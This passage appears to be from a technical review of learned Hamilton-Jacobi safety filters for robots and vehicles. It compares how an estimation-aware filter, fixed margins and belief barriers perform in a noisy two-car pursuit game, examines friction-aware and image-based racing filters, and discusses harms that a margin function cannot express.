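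Their estimation-aware filter solves the game for the estimate instead of the true position. Its state has six numbers: two estimated coordinates, the relative heading, and three numbers that describe the uncertainty. The opponent chooses the pursuer's steering and also how far each measurement departs from what the estimate predicts, up to three standard deviations. The margin function becomes

$$\ell=\sqrt{\hat x_1^2+\hat x_2^2}-\beta-3\sqrt{\lambda}$$

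where the hats mark estimated coordinates, β is the capture radius and λ is the variance of the estimate in its most uncertain direction. A normally distributed error in two dimensions exceeds three standard deviations with a probability of at most e^(−9/2), or 1.1%. While the value is positive, the chance that the cars are touching at any given moment is therefore no more than 1.1%.

In the test, the evader tried to hold a straight course, with a filter that could take over. The pursuer saw the true state and steered by the worst-case rule of the standard game. Each setting had 7,500 five-second rollouts, with 500 random noise sequences for each of 15 starting positions. The starting positions and noise sequences were the same for every filter. The table's columns give the initial standard deviation of the position estimate.

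| Filter | Collisions, 3 cm | Collisions, 16 cm | Collisions, 22 cm | Rollouts with any intervention (3, 16, 22 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 28.0% | 25.4% | – |
| Standard | 30.4% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 22.8%, 21.1%, 19.7% |
| Standard, 67 cm extra margin | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 76.8%, 55.9%, 46.7% |
| Standard, 82 cm extra margin | 7.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 85.5%, 64.3%, 52.7% |
| Belief barrier | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 76.1%, 60.6%, 51.4% |
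| Estimation-aware | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 100%, 98.8%, 91.3% |

The standard filter used a grid solution of the ordinary game, so it would score almost perfectly in the benchmark, but here it prevented about one collision in 30. With the smallest starting uncertainty, more rollouts ended in a collision than had any intervention, so the cars collided without the filter ever acting in at least 7.6% of rollouts. When the filter did act, its first intervention came after 1.4 to 1.8 seconds on average, which was often too late.

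Adding a fixed margin greatly reduced collisions, but the collision rate was still 4% to 11%. The belief barrier, which limits how fast an uncertainty-adjusted distance may shrink, did about as well as the larger margin. Unlike these two methods, the estimation-aware filter accounts for how future measurements will shift the estimate during the chase. It first acted after 0.16 to 0.63 seconds.

Collisions became rarer as the starting uncertainty grew, even without a filter, probably because the cars began farther apart. Every start lay 30 centimetres outside the estimation-aware tube, which is larger when the uncertainty is larger.

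The extra safety required much more caution. In slices at fixed heading and uncertainty, the estimation-aware tube averaged 13.6 to 37 times the area of the standard tube, depending on the uncertainty. The filter also intervened at least once in 91% to 100% of rollouts, although the rollouts started so close to the filter's own boundary that intervention was likely. Paudel and Borquez attribute this caution to the large noise and to treating measurement errors as adversarial.

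A fixed margin of more than 82 centimetres might have prevented as many collisions in the two-car test. Two other simulations, without a pursuer, compare the estimation-aware filter with fixed margins large enough to prevent every collision in 2,000 rollouts. The filter also had no collisions in either simulation. A drone began to avoid an obstacle 1.63 metres from its centre with the fixed margin, compared with 1.41 metres with the filter. For a car driving past an obstacle, the fixed margin intervened in 49% of steps and the filter in 29%. Adapting the margin to the current uncertainty therefore avoids some needless intervention.

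The collision rate of 2.5% is consistent with the limit of 1.1%, because the limit applies to a single moment and a chase has many. If the estimation errors at ten moments were independent, a 1.1% risk at each would give a total risk of more than 10%. The learned value also had errors. Where the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the six variables reduce to four, and Paudel and Borquez could compute the answer on a grid. The learned and computed tubes overlapped by 0.92 to 0.95, and the network classified 4% to 8.5% of the lost states as safe. Because the grid provides a known answer, at least part of the noisy-sensor problem can serve as a benchmark.

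The guarantee also requires the estimator to report its own uncertainty correctly. In these simulations it had the true noise levels. Glare from a low sun might cause a camera to report an error of ten centimetres when the real error is a metre, and the filter would then add a margin ten times too small.

### Wet roads and a racing car

Equations of motion contain parameters that change from day to day. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, that is about 20 metres on a dry road with μ = 1 and 51 metres on a wet road with μ = 0.4. A value function computed for the dry road would wrongly classify a car 30 metres from a wall as safe on the wet road, even if it was exact for the dry one.

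Sahin and colleagues therefore train one value function that takes as inputs the friction coefficient, the strength of the disturbance and the shape of the track ahead. In simulations on 11 tracks that were not in the training data, it kept the car within the boundaries at every friction level they tested. The car's speed was within 0.09 metres per second of its speed under value functions trained for the particular track or friction level. The filter still has to be given the friction coefficient. A safety margin can absorb some error in that figure, but ConDR's mismatch test showed that the size of the margin limits how much.

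Feng and colleagues first tested their image-based racing network in simulation, at up to 10 metres per second. The opponent in training was a disturbance that could push the car sideways and weaken its steering and acceleration. The network received an overhead image showing where the track was free, four measurements of the car's motion, and a number for the strength of the disturbance. Training on 20 tracks took about an hour.

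The filter worked with a deliberately badly tuned planner. At each step it tried out a batch of possible commands and kept those after which the value would still be high enough. The requirement was

$$V(x')\ \ge\ \max\{(1-h)\,V(x),\ 0\}$$

where x′ is the next state and h is the time step in seconds. The value may fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. Of the commands that met the requirement, the filter chose the one closest to the planner's, and if none did, it switched to the learned safe policy. Feng and colleagues also lowered V by a fixed amount beforehand, which they set with Lin and Bansal's random-start procedure.

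In 50 trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car had no collisions, either on the training tracks or on three new ones, and averaged more than 9 metres per second. Without the filter, the planner crashed in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on the new ones.

The researchers then trained the network further on small tracks and used it to drive a physical model car on a track it had not seen. A laptop computed the commands and sent them over Wi-Fi, with a total delay of about 50 milliseconds. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the car travels about 7.5 centimetres in that time. The car completed ten laps without a collision, at an average of 1.07 metres per second. Without the filter, it hit the boundary three times in the first lap.

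This is good evidence that the method can cope with delays and an imperfect model. It doesn't show that a score in a pursuit-evasion game predicts anything about a real car, because Feng and colleagues trained the network for racing and it never played such a game. Nobody knows the true value for racing, so the result shows that the filter improved a bad planner but not how close it came to the best possible filter. The trial also avoided the problem of noisy observation by using cameras around the room to locate the car, because the car's own laser scanner lost track of its position at higher speeds. MADR's trials with TurtleBots come closer to a test of transfer, since the networks had trained for the same game that the robots played on a real floor.

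### From small games to large ones

The racing network takes in more than 16,000 numbers, but the simulated car's state has only seven variables: its two position coordinates, heading, speed, rate of turning, steering angle and sideways slip angle. The image represents this state and the car's surroundings. Success in the racing task shows that the method can handle large inputs, but not that it can handle a game with many independent players.

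The number of state variables does not reliably measure difficulty either. On the 80-variable system where Feng and colleagues found their method far more accurate than ISAACS, a successor of DeepReach did about as well as theirs. They also tried their method and the DeepReach successor on two smaller problems: the two cars passing a stranded vehicle (10 variables) and the drone flying through a gate (13 variables). For each method, they measured the share of states that random testing could certify with a failure rate of at most 1%. The share was zero on both problems for the DeepReach successor. For their own method, it was 3.76% of all states in the first problem and 3.65% in the second, where most random starts are hopeless.

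The larger system is easier because nearly all of its variables follow the same simple equation, while the two smaller problems have sharp corners in the value function or a long horizon. A tester who had seen only the result for 80 variables would have chosen the wrong method for 10 variables. Results can also change between games of similar size. MADR was the best learned method in the TurtleBot game but allowed more collisions than DeepReach or ConDR in the two-car comparison, though its shorter training there may partly explain this.

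Some difficulties never come up in the two-car game because its value has kinks but no jumps. The value does jump when the payoff adds up costs and treats any collision as infinitely bad. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a function on the interval from −1 to 1 that is −1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. A program that checks the slope at random points will almost certainly miss the jump, so it will accept a function that is 0 everywhere. They add solved examples from both sides of the jump to the training data, which helps. Their simulations with vehicles and drones also confirm that an accurate value doesn't ensure safe steering.

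The two-car game is therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones. A method that fails with three variables and a known answer is unlikely to be sound with thirty. One that succeeds can handle kinks, an opponent and bang-bang steering at that size. Tests on larger problems whose values can still be computed are needed to find out whether it can handle more.

### Harms without a margin function

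All of these tests also depend on ℓ, which someone has to define. Even for a car on a track, there is more than one way to define it. Sahin and colleagues measure the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the edge without allowing for the car's width, so a car with two wheels over the line can count as being within the boundaries. This case is easy to fix by subtracting half the car's width from the distance.

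Testing a controller is harder when nobody has a formula for the failure. A robot that clears a table should not spill a drink, but a spill is difficult to express in terms of joint angles. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes an approach in which a network learns a model of the robot's surroundings from recorded runs labeled for failure, and reachability analysis then uses the learned failure set. This extends the method to many more tasks, but there is no longer a known answer to test against. A tester can check whether the robot avoids the states that the network classifies as failures, but even a perfect solution of the game doesn't show whether the network classifies them correctly.

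The problem grows with the range of things a robot can do. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that more capable robots need a more nuanced idea of safety, and that no training will cover every situation they may meet.

Some harms depend on past states as well as the present one. Hearing damage, for instance, depends on a worker's noise exposure over a whole shift. An extra state variable that adds up the exposure solves this, just as a variable that records the smallest margin so far does in a chase.

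Other harms can be seen only by comparing many runs. For example, a delivery robot might give way to people on foot more often than to people in wheelchairs, while avoiding contact by a comfortable margin in every encounter. No set of states within a single run can represent this unfairness.

People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. One relative may want a care robot to stay out of a patient's way whenever the patient objects, while another may want it to block the door if the patient tries to leave at night. They would define different failure sets. The HJI equation has a solution for either set, but that solution doesn't help them choose between the two.
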